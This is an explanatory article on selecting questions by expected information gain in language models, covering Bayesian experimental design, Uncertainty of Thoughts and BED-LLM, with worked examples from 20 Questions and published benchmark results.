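# Choosing questions by expected information gain in language models at inference time

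## What does it mean to choose a question by how much it is expected to teach?

Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much a question is likely to reduce uncertainty, before it is answered. It comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that uses calculation to choose experiments. In recent years researchers have applied it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. These models often lack information they need, such as the illness behind a patient's symptoms or the kind of film a user enjoys, and can ask questions to find it. In methods based on EIG, the model drafts several possible questions, a program estimates the EIG of each from the model's own predictions, and the user receives the question with the highest estimate.

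The game 20 Questions is a simple example of the problem. One player, the answerer, thinks of an object, and the other, the questioner, has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. The object is the target, written θ, and each thing it might be is a hypothesis. "Is it a penguin?" is a poor first question because the answer will almost certainly be no, which leaves nearly every hypothesis possible. "Is it alive?" is better because either answer rules out a large share of them. A questioner who could halve the remaining hypotheses every time would need only twenty questions to identify one object among 1,048,576. Few real questions divide the hypotheses so evenly, and people sometimes answer wrongly, so the questioner needs a way to compare imperfect questions.

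### Belief, likelihood and entropy

The questioner's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each hypothesis, that add up to 1. Suppose the target is one of eight animals: dog, cat, horse, cow, eagle, penguin, salmon or frog. Nothing favours any of them at the start, so each has a probability of 1/8. To learn from an answer, the questioner also needs its likelihood under each hypothesis, which is the probability of that answer if the hypothesis is true. For the question "Is it a mammal?", the likelihood of "yes" is close to 1 for the dog and close to 0 for the salmon.

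To combine the two with Bayes' rule, the questioner multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the answer, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. If the answerer never errs, a "yes" to the mammal question leaves a probability of 1/4 on each of the four mammals and 0 on the rest. This is hard elimination, which removes every hypothesis that contradicts the answer. If the answerer gets one answer in ten wrong, the same "yes" leaves 0.225 on each mammal and 0.025 on each of the others. This soft update keeps the penguin possible, so later answers can still raise its probability.

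Entropy measures how widely a belief spreads over the hypotheses. Its formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the hypotheses and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A belief that puts everything on one animal has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even belief over eight animals has 3 bits, which is also the number of perfectly even yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of the eight.

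### One quantity, two formulas

Before asking question x, the questioner does not know which answer y will come back, but the current belief and the likelihoods together give a probability for each possible answer. The questioner can therefore imagine each answer in turn, work out the belief that would follow, and average the resulting entropies, giving the more probable answers more weight. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the EIG as the average fall:

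EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, x)].

The first term is the target's current entropy, and the second is its expected entropy after the answer, where E is the average over answers.

The same number comes out of a second formula:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E[H(y | θ, x)].

Here the first term is the entropy of the answer, or how unpredictable the answer currently is. The second is the entropy the answer would still have if the questioner knew the target, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by the questioner's belief in each. The two formulas agree because the total uncertainty about the target and the answer together equals the uncertainty about the target plus what remains about the answer once the target is known, and also equals the uncertainty about the answer plus what remains about the target once the answer is known. Setting these two sums equal and rearranging them turns one formula into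 the other. Both formulas give what information theorists call the mutual information between target and answer.

The second formula also shows what makes a question good. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes the best choice as one for which the overall prediction is highly uncertain but each hypothesis predicts its answer confidently. The uncertainty then comes from disagreement among the hypotheses, and an answer settles part of that disagreement.

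Both formulas average the gain over the possible answers. This average is never negative, and it is zero only when the answer and the target are independent (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*). But one particular answer can leave the questioner less certain than before. Suppose the questioner gives the cat a probability of 93% and each of the other seven animals 1%, an entropy of 0.56 bits. If the answer to "Is it a cat?" is "no", seven equally likely animals remain and the entropy rises to 2.81 bits. The question was still worth asking because its expected gain was 0.37 bits, and the answer also corrected a belief that was confident and wrong.

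### Eight animals and four questions

With the eight animals equally likely again, the second formula gives the following values, in bits.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy of the answer once the target is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a mammal?", with correct answers every time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Does it bark?", with correct answers every time | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
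| "Is it a mammal?", with wrong answers 10% of the time | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Any question that the answerer settles by tossing a coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The mammal question splits the animals four against four, and either answer reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2. The barking question splits them one against seven. One time in eight, the answer identifies the dog and removes all 3 bits. Seven times in eight, it leaves seven animals and 2.81 bits. The expected entropy afterwards is therefore 2.46 bits, and the expected gain is 0.54 bits.

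Errors reduce the gain more than one might expect. If the answerer misreports one time in ten, the answer to the mammal question is as unpredictable as before, but 0.47 bits of that unpredictability now come from the answerer's mistakes. The gain falls to 0.53 bits, slightly below that of the lopsided question with reliable answers. In the last row, the questioner has no idea what the answer will be, but learns nothing from hearing it because all of the unpredictability comes from the coin.

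### When the entropy of the answer is enough

Many methods assume deterministic answers, where each hypothesis fixes the answer to every question. For example, a dog barks, a salmon does not, and the answerer always reports this correctly. The answer then has no entropy once the target is known, so the second term of the second formula is zero and the EIG equals the entropy of the answer. If the questions are yes-or-no and all hypotheses are equally likely, the questioner can count how many hypotheses imply "yes" and how many imply "no", and choose the question that comes closest to an even split. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) list five earlier attempts to choose a language model's questions by information that generally rest on this assumption, including Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that simulates how the conversation might continue.

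The shortcut doesn't change the ranking if every question is equally noisy. If the answerer misreports one answer in ten whatever the question, for example, the second term subtracts the same 0.47 bits from every score. But the ranking can be wrong when some questions have clearer answers than others. In the table, the entropy of the answer alone would rank the coin toss equal to the best question and above "Does it bark?". Houlsby and colleagues describe the same failure in older work on choosing training examples for classifiers. Maximum entropy sampling ignores the second term, and in toy demonstrations it kept choosing examples whose labels were inherently uncertain.

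Many questions in ordinary conversation have unpredictable answers but teach the questioner little about what they want to know. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a questioner trying to identify a celebrity, a man born in the twentieth century. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, close to the 0.97 bits for "Is this person European?". But the expected information gain (EIG) is 0.01 bits for the question about metal and 0.80 bits for the one about Europe, because knowing who the person is would hardly help anyone answer the first but would nearly always settle the second. Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, describes the limiting case, in which a system learning a user's taste in films considers a question whose answer is completely unpredictable but has no bearing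 on films, so its EIG is zero.

### Why the second formula is usually easier to compute

The first formula requires updating the belief separately for every possible answer to every candidate question, then computing the entropy of each updated belief. Houlsby and colleagues point out that such updates can require a lot of computation and that entropies over complicated unknowns are usually intractable. The second formula uses only the current belief and takes entropies over answers. For a yes-or-no question, each of those entropies involves just two probabilities.

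The difference between the formulas hardly matters with eight animals, because the questioner can write down the full table of likelihoods and compute either formula from it. It matters when there are too many hypotheses to list and the questioner has to work from samples. Consider a question that halves the 1,048,576 equally likely objects, whose entropy is 20 bits. Suppose the questioner applies the first formula by drawing twenty objects from the present belief and another twenty from the belief that would follow each answer. The twenty objects in each sample will almost certainly all be different, so the entropy computed directly from each sample is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The estimated gain is then zero, although the true gain is 1 bit.

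The second formula gives a much better estimate from the same small sample. The questioner counts how many of the twenty objects imply a "yes", and the resulting share typically differs from the true share of one half by about 11 percentage points. An error of that size changes the estimated entropy of the answer by only about 0.04 bits.

This advantage depends on short answers. Rainforth and colleagues explain that if a question has few possible answers, one can average the likelihood of each over the sampled hypotheses. If the answers are long or continuous, every sampled answer needs its own estimate of how probable it was, nested inside the main estimate. For most problems, the mean squared error of the standard nested method then falls no faster than the amount of computing raised to the power −2/3, while the error of an ordinary average is inversely proportional to the amount of computing.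 Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as much computing instead of ten. Choudhury and colleagues accordingly restrict their questions to multiple choice. They also note that the preference can reverse. If a doctor asks a patient to describe a pain in their own words and only five diagnoses are possible, the uncertainty over diagnoses is easier to estimate, and the first formula may suit the case better.

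### The loop of asking and updating

A single answer seldom identifies the target, so the questioner works in rounds. In each round, it proposes candidate questions, scores each by its expected information gain (EIG) under its current belief over the hypotheses, and asks the one with the highest score. It then uses the answer to update its belief before the next round.

A question's score changes from round to round because it depends on what the questioner currently believes. At the start of the animal game, "Does it bark?" scores 0.54 bits. After a reliable "yes" to the mammal question, it scores 0.81 bits, because the dog is now one of four remaining animals. If the questioner then learns that the animal eats meat, only the dog and the cat remain, and the barking question scores 1 bit. Repeating the mammal question would score zero, because the questioner already has a reliable answer.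 Rainforth and colleagues report that choosing each question in light of earlier answers usually works better than fixing the list in advance.

The gains from successive questions add up to the gain from the whole sequence, as Ebrahimi and colleagues show. In the animal game, three questions that each split the remaining animals evenly and are answered reliably gain 1 bit each, which removes the initial 3 bits of uncertainty. Repeating a question gains less. If the answerer errs one time in ten, the mammal question gains 0.53 bits the first time and, if the errors are independent, 0.21 bits the second time. An answerer who believes that penguins are mammals will repeat the mistake, so asking again will gain nothing.

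This procedure is greedy because it scores a question by the next answer alone and ignores the later questions that answer would make possible. Houlsby and colleagues accept this shortcut because finding the best set of queries is in general NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases, and because earlier theoretical work had shown that greedy selection can come close to the optimum.

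### Lindley and the history of the measure

Claude Shannon introduced entropy into the theory of communication in 1948 to measure how much of a message gets through a noisy channel. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied the idea to science. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that Lindley treated the unknown quantity as the source of a signal and the experiment as the noisy channel carrying it to the observer, so the information an experiment provides is the amount that gets through. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

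That purpose fits a little awkwardly with ordinary decision theory, in which the experimenter first says what the results are for. Lindley himself later took a decision-theoretic approach. Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, summarise his 1972 argument that the experimenter should choose a utility function that reflects the purpose of the experiment, then choose the design with the highest expected utility. In 1979 Bernardo connected the two views. He observed that scientists often have no clear idea of the utility of their results, and he proved that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the final decision is to report a set of probabilities and the report is scored by a logarithmic rule.

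Bernardo's result also shows when EIG is the wrong goal. A bit of information counts equally toward EIG whichever hypotheses it helps distinguish. For a doctor, a question that separates two harmless rashes is worth much less than one that separates a harmless rash from meningitis, but a plain EIG score does not reflect that difference.

For decades, the theory was developed much further than it was applied. In 1995 Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one true case study in which researchers had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a real scientific experiment before carrying it out. Rainforth and colleagues give several reasons for the slow uptake, including a lack of expertise in the fields that might have used the method, but they think the largest barrier was probably the computation needed to calculate and maximise the EIG, especially when each decision has to be quick. Machine learning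 researchers adopted the measure as a way to choose training data. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay warned that the criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". The warning applies to every later version. If the answerer is thinking of a whale, which is not among the eight animals, the questioner can still ask three questions with a calculated gain of 1 bit each and become certain that the animal is a cow.

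### What a language model adds

Computing EIG requires a set of hypotheses, a probability distribution over them, and the likelihood of every answer to every question under each hypothesis. For a physics experiment or a clinical trial, specialists can often write these down as equations or a computer simulation. Nobody has written such a model for everything a player of 20 Questions might have in mind, or for all the tastes a filmgoer might have.

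When no specialist is available, a language model can list hypotheses that fit the answers so far and draft questions that might distinguish between them, all in ordinary language. A hypothesis can be a single word such as "penguin" or, in the film experiments of Choudhury and colleagues, a paragraph describing what someone likes to watch. The model can also supply likelihoods, because it assigns probabilities to possible next words. A prompt that names the penguin and asks whether it is a mammal yields a probability for "yes" and another for "no". Rainforth and colleagues show that any process that can generate hypotheses together with answers is enough to define an expected information gain.

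A statistician's model, however, provides one consistent set of probabilities, which is why the two formulas are equal. Language models do not guarantee this consistency. Choudhury and colleagues point out that generating a hypothesis first and then an answer generally implies different probabilities from generating them in the reverse order. Two programs that use the same model and the same question can therefore compute different gains if they use different formulas. MacKay's warning also matters more here, because the list of hypotheses is now whatever the model happened to produce.

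All of this happens at inference time, while the model is in use after training. The answers change the belief and the text that the model receives, but not the model's parameters. Houlsby and colleagues, by contrast, chose queries to obtain data for training a classifier. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, training a language model further to ask better questions without any explicit calculation. Choudhury and colleagues prefer to work at inference time because the data needed for fine-tuning, such as an individual user's unknown preferences, are rarely available beforehand, and because the same procedure can run on any existing model. They regard the two approaches as complementary, since a model that drafts better questions also supplies better candidates for the calculation.

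## How does Uncertainty of Thoughts pick a question by simulating the conversation?

Uncertainty of Thoughts (UoT) chooses a language model's next question by simulating several rounds of the conversation that could follow. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed it for tasks in which a model has to find something out by asking, such as diagnosing a patient, tracing a fault in a car or playing 20 Questions. UoT also counts the information the model could gain from later questions, which a greedy questioner does not. The method needs the model only to write questions and lists, so it works even with models that do not reveal their next-word probabilities.

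### Building the tree

The method starts from a list of hypotheses, which Hu and colleagues call the possibility set. Suppose it contains the eight animals from the earlier example. The program prompts the model for m candidate yes-or-no questions and adds two answer nodes, "yes" and "no", below each one. Under each answer node the model drafts m more questions, as if it had received that answer, and each of those questions branches into "yes" and "no" again. The tree stops at a fixed depth. In the experiments m was 3 and the simulation ran for three rounds, so a full tree contains 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 questions, only one of which is put to the answerer.

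The program also has to determine which hypotheses each imagined answer would rule out. As Hu and colleagues describe the algorithm, it uses a second prompt to have a model play the answerer and sort the remaining hypotheses into a "yes" group and a "no" group. For "Is it a mammal?", the four mammals go into the "yes" group and the other four animals into the "no" group. Each answer node keeps only its own group, which is hard elimination.

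The prompts that Hu and colleagues published combine the two jobs by having the model write a question, list the hypotheses under "YES" and "NO", and count each list. They also require the two counts to differ by no more than one, which pushes the model toward even splits before the program scores anything.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) prove in *Game of Thought* that splitting the hypotheses evenly is optimal if they are all equally likely, their number is a power of two, and the questioner can ask any yes-or-no question. In practice, the question that gives the best split may be strange. When Cui and colleagues reused the UoT prompt for 20 Questions, the model generated questions such as whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M. They considered such questions unsuitable for realistic settings, where people may find them hard to answer, and wrote another prompt that told the model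 to avoid them.

### The reward for one question

UoT can start from any probabilities for the hypotheses. Hu and colleagues had no informative ones for their experiments, so they used a uniform prior, which gives every hypothesis the same probability. The probability of "yes" is then the share of remaining hypotheses in the "yes" group. Cui and colleagues object that a uniform prior is unlikely to fit the real world, where some targets come up more often than others.

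Because UoT assumes deterministic answers, the expected information gain (EIG) of a question equals the entropy of its answer. Hu and colleagues divide that entropy by a penalty for uneven splits:

R = (−p_Y log₂ p_Y − p_N log₂ p_N) / (1 + |p_Y − p_N| / λ).

Here p_Y and p_N are the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and λ is a positive number that controls the penalty for uneven splits. A smaller λ makes the penalty larger.

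For a 4/4 split, both probabilities are 0.5, so the penalty disappears and the reward is 1 whatever the value of λ. For a 6/2 split, the entropy of the answer is 0.81 bits and the probabilities differ by 0.5. With λ = 1, the reward is 0.81 / 1.5 = 0.54. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.4, which lowers the reward further.

| Split of eight hypotheses | No penalty (EIG in bits) | Reward with λ = 1 | Reward with λ = 0.4 |
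|---|---|---|---|
| 4/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5/3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 6/2 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 7/1 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Hu and colleagues call this sharpening. They introduced it because plain EIG did not separate typical questions clearly enough, and they wanted to discourage very specific questions while many hypotheses remained. If the program looked only at the next answer, sharpening would never change its choice, since the plain and sharpened scores both rank yes-or-no questions by how evenly they split the hypotheses. Sharpening can change the choice only when the program adds up rewards over several questions.

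### Adding down the tree and averaging back up

The program adds the rewards along each path from the first question to the end of the tree, then averages these totals back up the tree. At each answer node, it takes the plain average over the follow-up questions. At each question, it averages the results for "yes" and "no", weighted by the probability of each answer. The program actually asks the candidate question with the highest final average.

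In a small example with λ = 1, two rounds of questions and two follow-ups after each answer, "Is it a mammal?" splits the eight animals evenly and has a reward of 1. After "yes", the model might draft "Does it eat meat?", which splits the four mammals evenly for a reward of 1, and "Does it bark?", which splits them one against three for a reward of 0.54. After "no", "Does it have feathers?" and "Can it fly?" have rewards of 1 and 0.54. The path totals on each side are 2 and 1.54, so the score for "Is it a mammal?" is their average, 1.77.

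"Is it a bird?" splits the animals two against six and earns 0.54. After "yes", any question that separates the eagle from the penguin brings the path total to 1.54. After "no", "Is it a mammal?" brings the total to 1.23 and "Does it bark?" brings it to 0.93, for an average of 1.08. Weighting the totals by the probabilities of "yes" (1/4) and "no" (3/4) gives the bird question a score of 1.20. The mammal question scores higher, so Uncertainty of Thoughts chooses it instead.

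Hu and colleagues report that averaging over the possible follow-up questions worked better than taking the maximum, even though a real questioner would ask the best available follow-up instead of a random one. Once the real answer arrives, the program deletes the hypotheses that contradict it and builds a new tree from those that remain. Late in the conversation, from the fourteenth question in 20 Questions and the third in medical diagnosis, the program also instructs the model to start naming the target.

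### What sharpening does to the total

Without sharpening, each reward is an EIG, so the average total reward for a sequence of questions is the entropy the sequence removes. A questioner who starts with a 6/2 split and then divides the remaining animals as evenly as possible earns 3 bits on average by the time one animal is left, the same as with three even splits.

Sharpening breaks this identity. With λ = 1, the three even splits still score 3, but the sequence that opens with a 6/2 split scores 2.56 on average, even though it removes the same 3 bits. The lower score is partly reasonable, because the sequence with the uneven opening takes 3.25 questions on average instead of 3. But the sharpened total can also favour a plan that removes less entropy. Suppose the follow-ups to a 4/4 split can only divide each group of four 3/1, while the follow-ups to a 5/3 split can divide the five 3/2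 and the three 2/1. The second plan removes more entropy over two questions (1.91 bits against 1.81), but with λ = 0.4 it scores 1.18 and the first plan scores 1.36.

Sharpening made little difference when Hu and colleagues compared it with plain EIG on five datasets, using GPT-3.5 as the questioner. The success rate stayed the same on one dataset, rose by 2.8, 1.7 and 0.2 percentage points on three, and fell by 0.8 on the last. The largest difference was about three games out of 111.

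### Closed sets, open sets and pruning

In the closed-set version, the questioner receives the complete list of hypotheses at the start, for example the five diseases a patient might have. In the open-set version, the model writes its own list and revises it after every answer. Hu and colleagues tried list sizes from 5 to 50 and settled on ten hypotheses for 20 Questions and five for the medical and troubleshooting tasks. The model can base its first list on a patient's opening complaint. 20 Questions has no equivalent starting information, so the open-set version prompts the model directly for its first three questions and begins the simulation after that.

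Unlike the closed-set version, the open-set version can start from a list that omits the target, such as the whale in the animal game. The next rewrite of the list may add it, but the current question's score does not account for that possibility.

A third version, pruned UoT, simulates fewer questions. At each level, the program ranks the simulated questions by immediate reward, keeps the better half and builds the next level only under those. This uses about half as many tokens, the units in which language models read and write text. However, pruning can discard a question with a low immediate reward whose follow-ups would have been very informative.

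### How it differs from Tree of Thoughts

UoT takes its name and basic structure from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which a model explores several lines of reasoning instead of committing to one. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, such as one equation and the numbers left over. The model labels each one "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the five most promising at each step. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning.

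In that puzzle the solver chooses every branch, so the program can follow the best one and drop the rest. In a conversation, the answerer controls half of the branches. Following only the most promising branch would assume a favorable answer, so UoT averages over "yes" and "no". In Tree of Thoughts the model scores its own progress, while UoT computes a reward from the sizes of the two groups, though the model still decides which hypotheses belong in each group.

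### What the experiments found

Hu and colleagues tested UoT in 2024 with five models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. GPT-4 also played the answerer. The five datasets covered three tasks:

- **20 Questions.** Common contains 111 animals, places, foods and objects, and Things is a collection of 1,854 objects. The questioner had 20 turns.
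- **Medical diagnosis.** DX has 104 test dialogues covering five diseases. From MedDG, a larger collection, the researchers chose 500 conversations with a clear diagnosis, and here the simulated patient could answer in full sentences. The questioner had five turns in both.
- **Troubleshooting.** FloDial has 153 faults in cars and laptops, and the questioner had 20 turns.

The main baseline was direct prompting, in which the model was simply told to ask a question. In other baselines, the model explained its reasoning before each question (chain of thought), took the most frequent of 33 sampled questions (self-consistency), or revised a question until it split the hypotheses evenly enough (Reflexion). Hu and colleagues also ran Tree of Thoughts in its original form and in an adapted form, where they advised the model in the prompt to halve the possibilities. The table gives GPT-4's success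 rates in percent when it had the full list of hypotheses.

| Method | Common | Things | DX | MedDG | FloDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 50.5 | 30.5 | 91.3 | 72.3 | 43.7 |
| Chain of thought | 20.7 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 20.0 | 32.8 |
| Self-consistency | 55.1 | 18.5 | 48.5 | 26.7 | 42.5 |
| Reflexion | 67.6 | 31.5 | 52.5 | 30.3 | 28.6 |
| Tree of Thoughts, original | 28.8 | 18.5 | 70.3 | 60.3 | 40.4 |
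| Tree of Thoughts, adapted | 42.6 | 25.0 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 60.3 |
| UoT, pruned | 62.2 | 34.0 | 92.1 | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| UoT | 71.2 | 37.5 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 67.3 |

UoT had the highest success rate on every dataset. It improved on direct prompting most on FloDial, by 23.6 percentage points, and on Common, by 20.7. It also usually shortened conversations. The average fell from 17.1 turns to 11.8 on FloDial, though it stayed at 17.9 on Things. Several of the more elaborate baselines did worse than direct prompting, so extra computation alone does not explain UoT's results.

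The DX scores are harder to interpret. The difference between 91.3% and 97.0% is about six dialogues out of 104. DX also has only five diseases and allows five turns, so if a wrong guess uses up just one turn, a questioner could do very well by naming one disease after another. The number of turns is more informative here, and UoT reduced the average from 3.3 to 2.1.

On DX, having the list affected success far more than the choice of questioning method did. Without the list, GPT-4 with UoT reached only 49.1%, and direct prompting fell to 44.2%. UoT still beat direct prompting in all 25 open-set combinations of model and dataset.

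Hu and colleagues repeated the closed-set comparison three times with GPT-4 and Llama 3, and UoT's advantage was statistically significant on every dataset. These repeats show that the advantage was not due to chance in the models' random sampling, but they give less evidence of how large it would be with other targets.

### What the 38.1% figure means

Hu and colleagues report in their abstract that UoT improved the rate of successful completion by an average of 38.1% over direct prompting. This is a relative gain. The main results contain 50 comparisons, covering five models and five datasets with and without the list of hypotheses. The 50 relative gains average 38.2%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The same calculation for Llama 3 alone gives 46.6%, as reported in the paper. The average gain across all 50 comparisons is 10.8 percentage points.

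The relative figure gives a lot of weight to cases where direct prompting did badly. Llama 3's open-set success rate on FloDial rose from 11.1% to 26.1%, a gain of 15 percentage points but a relative gain of 135%. GPT-4's relative gain on DX was only 6%. Hu and colleagues reported an average gain of 57.8% in an earlier workshop version of the paper. The 38.1% figure is from the revision they posted in May 2024.

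### Testing the reward separately

UoT differs from direct prompting in more than its reward. It also prompts the model for even splits, tracks which hypotheses remain, and simulates several questions ahead. Comparing the two methods therefore cannot measure how much the reward contributes, so Hu and colleagues ran two further tests with GPT-4.

When the adapted Tree of Thoughts used the UoT reward instead of the model's own evaluation, its success rate rose from 33.8% to 45.3% in 20 Questions and from 60.3% to 66.0% in troubleshooting, but only from 85.1% to 85.6% in medical diagnosis. Replacing UoT's reward with the model's own evaluation lowered UoT's success rate by 5.9 percentage points in 20 Questions, 2.7 in medical diagnosis and 1.3 in troubleshooting.

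Calculating the reward worked better than asking GPT-4 to judge the questions, although the benefit was small outside 20 Questions. When GPT-4 judged the questions instead, UoT still scored 48.5% in 20 Questions, compared with 33.8% for the adapted Tree of Thoughts. Some of UoT's advantage must therefore come from other parts of the method, perhaps the explicit sorting of hypotheses or the way it combines scores across the tree. Hu and colleagues did not test those parts separately against Tree of Thoughts.

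### The cost of deleting hypotheses

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that real answers seldom divide hypotheses as cleanly as UoT assumes. In their example, a patient says they have no fever, which makes COVID-19 less likely but does not rule it out. If the model has put COVID-19 in the "yes" group for "Do you have a fever?", UoT discards it if the patient answers "no". They note that it would be more realistic for the two groups to overlap, since some hypotheses are compatible with either answer.

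One of the paper's medical dialogues shows another difficulty. The model asks a patient with stomach pain about dark stools or vomit that looks like coffee grounds. The patient replies that they haven't vomited but haven't noticed the colour of their stool. This answers half of the question, but the simulated tree has branches only for "yes" and "no".

The answerer can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues had people check a random 10% of the conversations, and GPT-4's intermediate answers were accurate 93.7% of the time in 20 Questions, 94.4% in medical diagnosis and 92.9% in troubleshooting. A wrong answer does no harm if the sorting step made the same mistake about the target. If the answer and the sorting step disagree, UoT deletes the target, and the closed-set version cannot recover it later.

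Hu and colleagues suggest using soft updates instead of deleting hypotheses. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested such a change on the Common list with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its version of UoT omitted the sharpening and scored each answer by its best follow-up instead of the average. With hard elimination, this version succeeded in 60.4% of games, barely more than 57.7% for direct prompting. With a soft update and a rule that let the questioner stop once one hypothesis was probable enough, it succeeded in 90.1%, but the average game grew from 7.2 questions to 12.8.

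## How does BED-LLM compute information gain from a model's answer probabilities?

BED-LLM, short for Bayesian Experimental Design with Large Language Models, computes information gain from the probability the model assigns to each answer under each hypothesis. This keeps the model's uncertainty about the answer in the calculation, whereas Uncertainty of Thoughts sorts hypotheses into a "yes" group and a "no" group. BED-LLM looks only one question ahead, and it works best when the model's next-word probabilities are available. Choudhury and colleagues released the method in August 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

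### From sampled guesses to a belief

Each round begins with a list of hypotheses that the model writes. In 20 Questions, the model is given only the target's category, such as animals. The program prompts the model for a diverse and representative set and samples at a high temperature, which makes less probable words appear more often. The model writes the hypotheses as a single list instead of answering the same prompt many times, so each new entry can differ from the ones before it.

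The program then checks every new hypothesis against every earlier answer. It prompts the model with the hypothesis and the earlier question, then reads the probability of the answer that the answerer gave. If this probability is below 0.2 for any question, the program deletes the hypothesis. Hypotheses from the previous round stay on the list if they pass the same test for the latest answer. If the program has fewer than 15 hypotheses, it repeats the sampling up to three times. Finally, it removes duplicates and gives the remaining hypotheses equal probability.

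Choudhury and colleagues added these steps because every model they evaluated regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, especially in longer conversations. They suggest that well-chosen questions make such contradictions more likely, because each answer covers something different and the model has to reconcile them all. The models' unfiltered guesses also repeated the same few hypotheses too often. Rainforth gives an example in which the questioner knows only that the target is famous for contributions to the arts and not to science. Of 200 independent samples, 93 were Vincent van Gogh, 44 were Salvador Dalí and 37 were Frida Kahlo. The other 26 were split among Georgia O'Keeffe, August Wilson and Auguste Rodin.

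Using those frequencies as the belief would distort the choice of question. "Is it Vincent van Gogh?" would split the belief almost evenly and score nearly 1 bit, while "Is this person a painter?" would score only 0.40 bits because 92% of the samples are painters. With equal weights on the six names, the van Gogh question scores 0.65 bits and the painter question scores 0.92. However, equal weights also discard any information the model has about which targets are more common.

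### Drafting the questions

In 20 Questions, the program next prompts the model for 15 candidate questions. The prompt includes the conversation, the current hypotheses, and an instruction to look for questions that would divide the hypotheses into roughly equal groups. If too few hypotheses are available, the prompt includes only the conversation.

Showing the hypotheses to the model can also cause overfitting, where a question separates the sampled hypotheses well but is less useful for the many others that the sample missed. Choudhury and colleagues found that this happened with complex, overlapping hypotheses, such as descriptions of people's tastes. Using one sample to draft questions and another to score them would avoid the problem but add a lot of computation, so for those tasks they draft questions from the conversation alone.

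All questions are multiple choice, so that each answer is a single token, such as "yes" or the letter B. The program can then read the probability of every possible answer directly.

### The estimator, worked with three animals

BED-LLM estimates the expected information gain (EIG) of a question x as

EIG(x) ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pₙ).

Here N is the number of hypotheses, pₙ is the model's probability distribution over the answers if hypothesis n is true, and p̄ is the average of those N distributions. The program subtracts the average entropy of the separate distributions from the entropy of the averaged one. This is the Bayesian experimental design formula that measures entropy over answers, but it uses a sample of hypotheses instead of the full belief.

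Suppose the dog, the penguin and the frog are the only hypotheses left. Two candidate questions are "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it cute?" *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) uses the second as an example of a question whose answer is ambiguous even when the target is known. The probabilities of "yes" in this table are invented, and the entropies are in bits.

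| | "Is it a mammal?" | "Is it cute?" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" for the dog | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Probability of "yes" for the penguin | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "yes" for the frog | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Entropy of the averaged distribution | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Average of the three separate entropies | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| EIG | 0.78 | 0.09 |

When the target animal is unknown, it is hard to predict the answer to either "Is it a mammal?" or "Is it cute?" Once the animal is known, the first answer is nearly certain, so most of the uncertainty about it came from not knowing the target. The second answer remains almost as uncertain as before. BED-LLM therefore chooses the mammal question, because its answer is expected to give more information about the target.

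Reading the probabilities directly gives a more precise estimate than sampling answers and counting them. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.98, ten sampled answers will all be "yes" about 82% of the time, and the program will then estimate an entropy of zero.

The estimate is biased when the sample of hypotheses is small, but the program uses it only to pick the highest-scoring question. Choudhury and colleagues tested the effect of sample size at the fifth turn of a game in which GPT-4o-mini was trying to identify the actress Saoirse Ronan. Estimates from 10 hypotheses put five candidate questions in the same order as estimates from 85. This result comes from one turn of one game, but it supports using a sample of about 15.

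### Why the entropy of the answer misleads

Several earlier methods left out the second part of the estimator and chose the question with the most uncertain answer. In the table, that part is 0.91 bits for the question of whether the animal is cute and 0.14 bits for the other question, so a program that used answer entropy alone would ask whether the animal is cute. It would also overrate the question about thrash and death metal, because knowing who the celebrity is hardly makes that answer easier to predict.

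An even-split method assumes deterministic answers. It assigns each hypothesis the answer it considers correct and chooses the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly. In the animal example, it would count the dog as a mammal and the other two as not, a one-to-two split. If it assigned each animal its more probable answer, it would count the dog and the penguin as cute and the frog as not, a two-to-one split. The two questions would tie, even though one has almost nine times the expected gain of the other.

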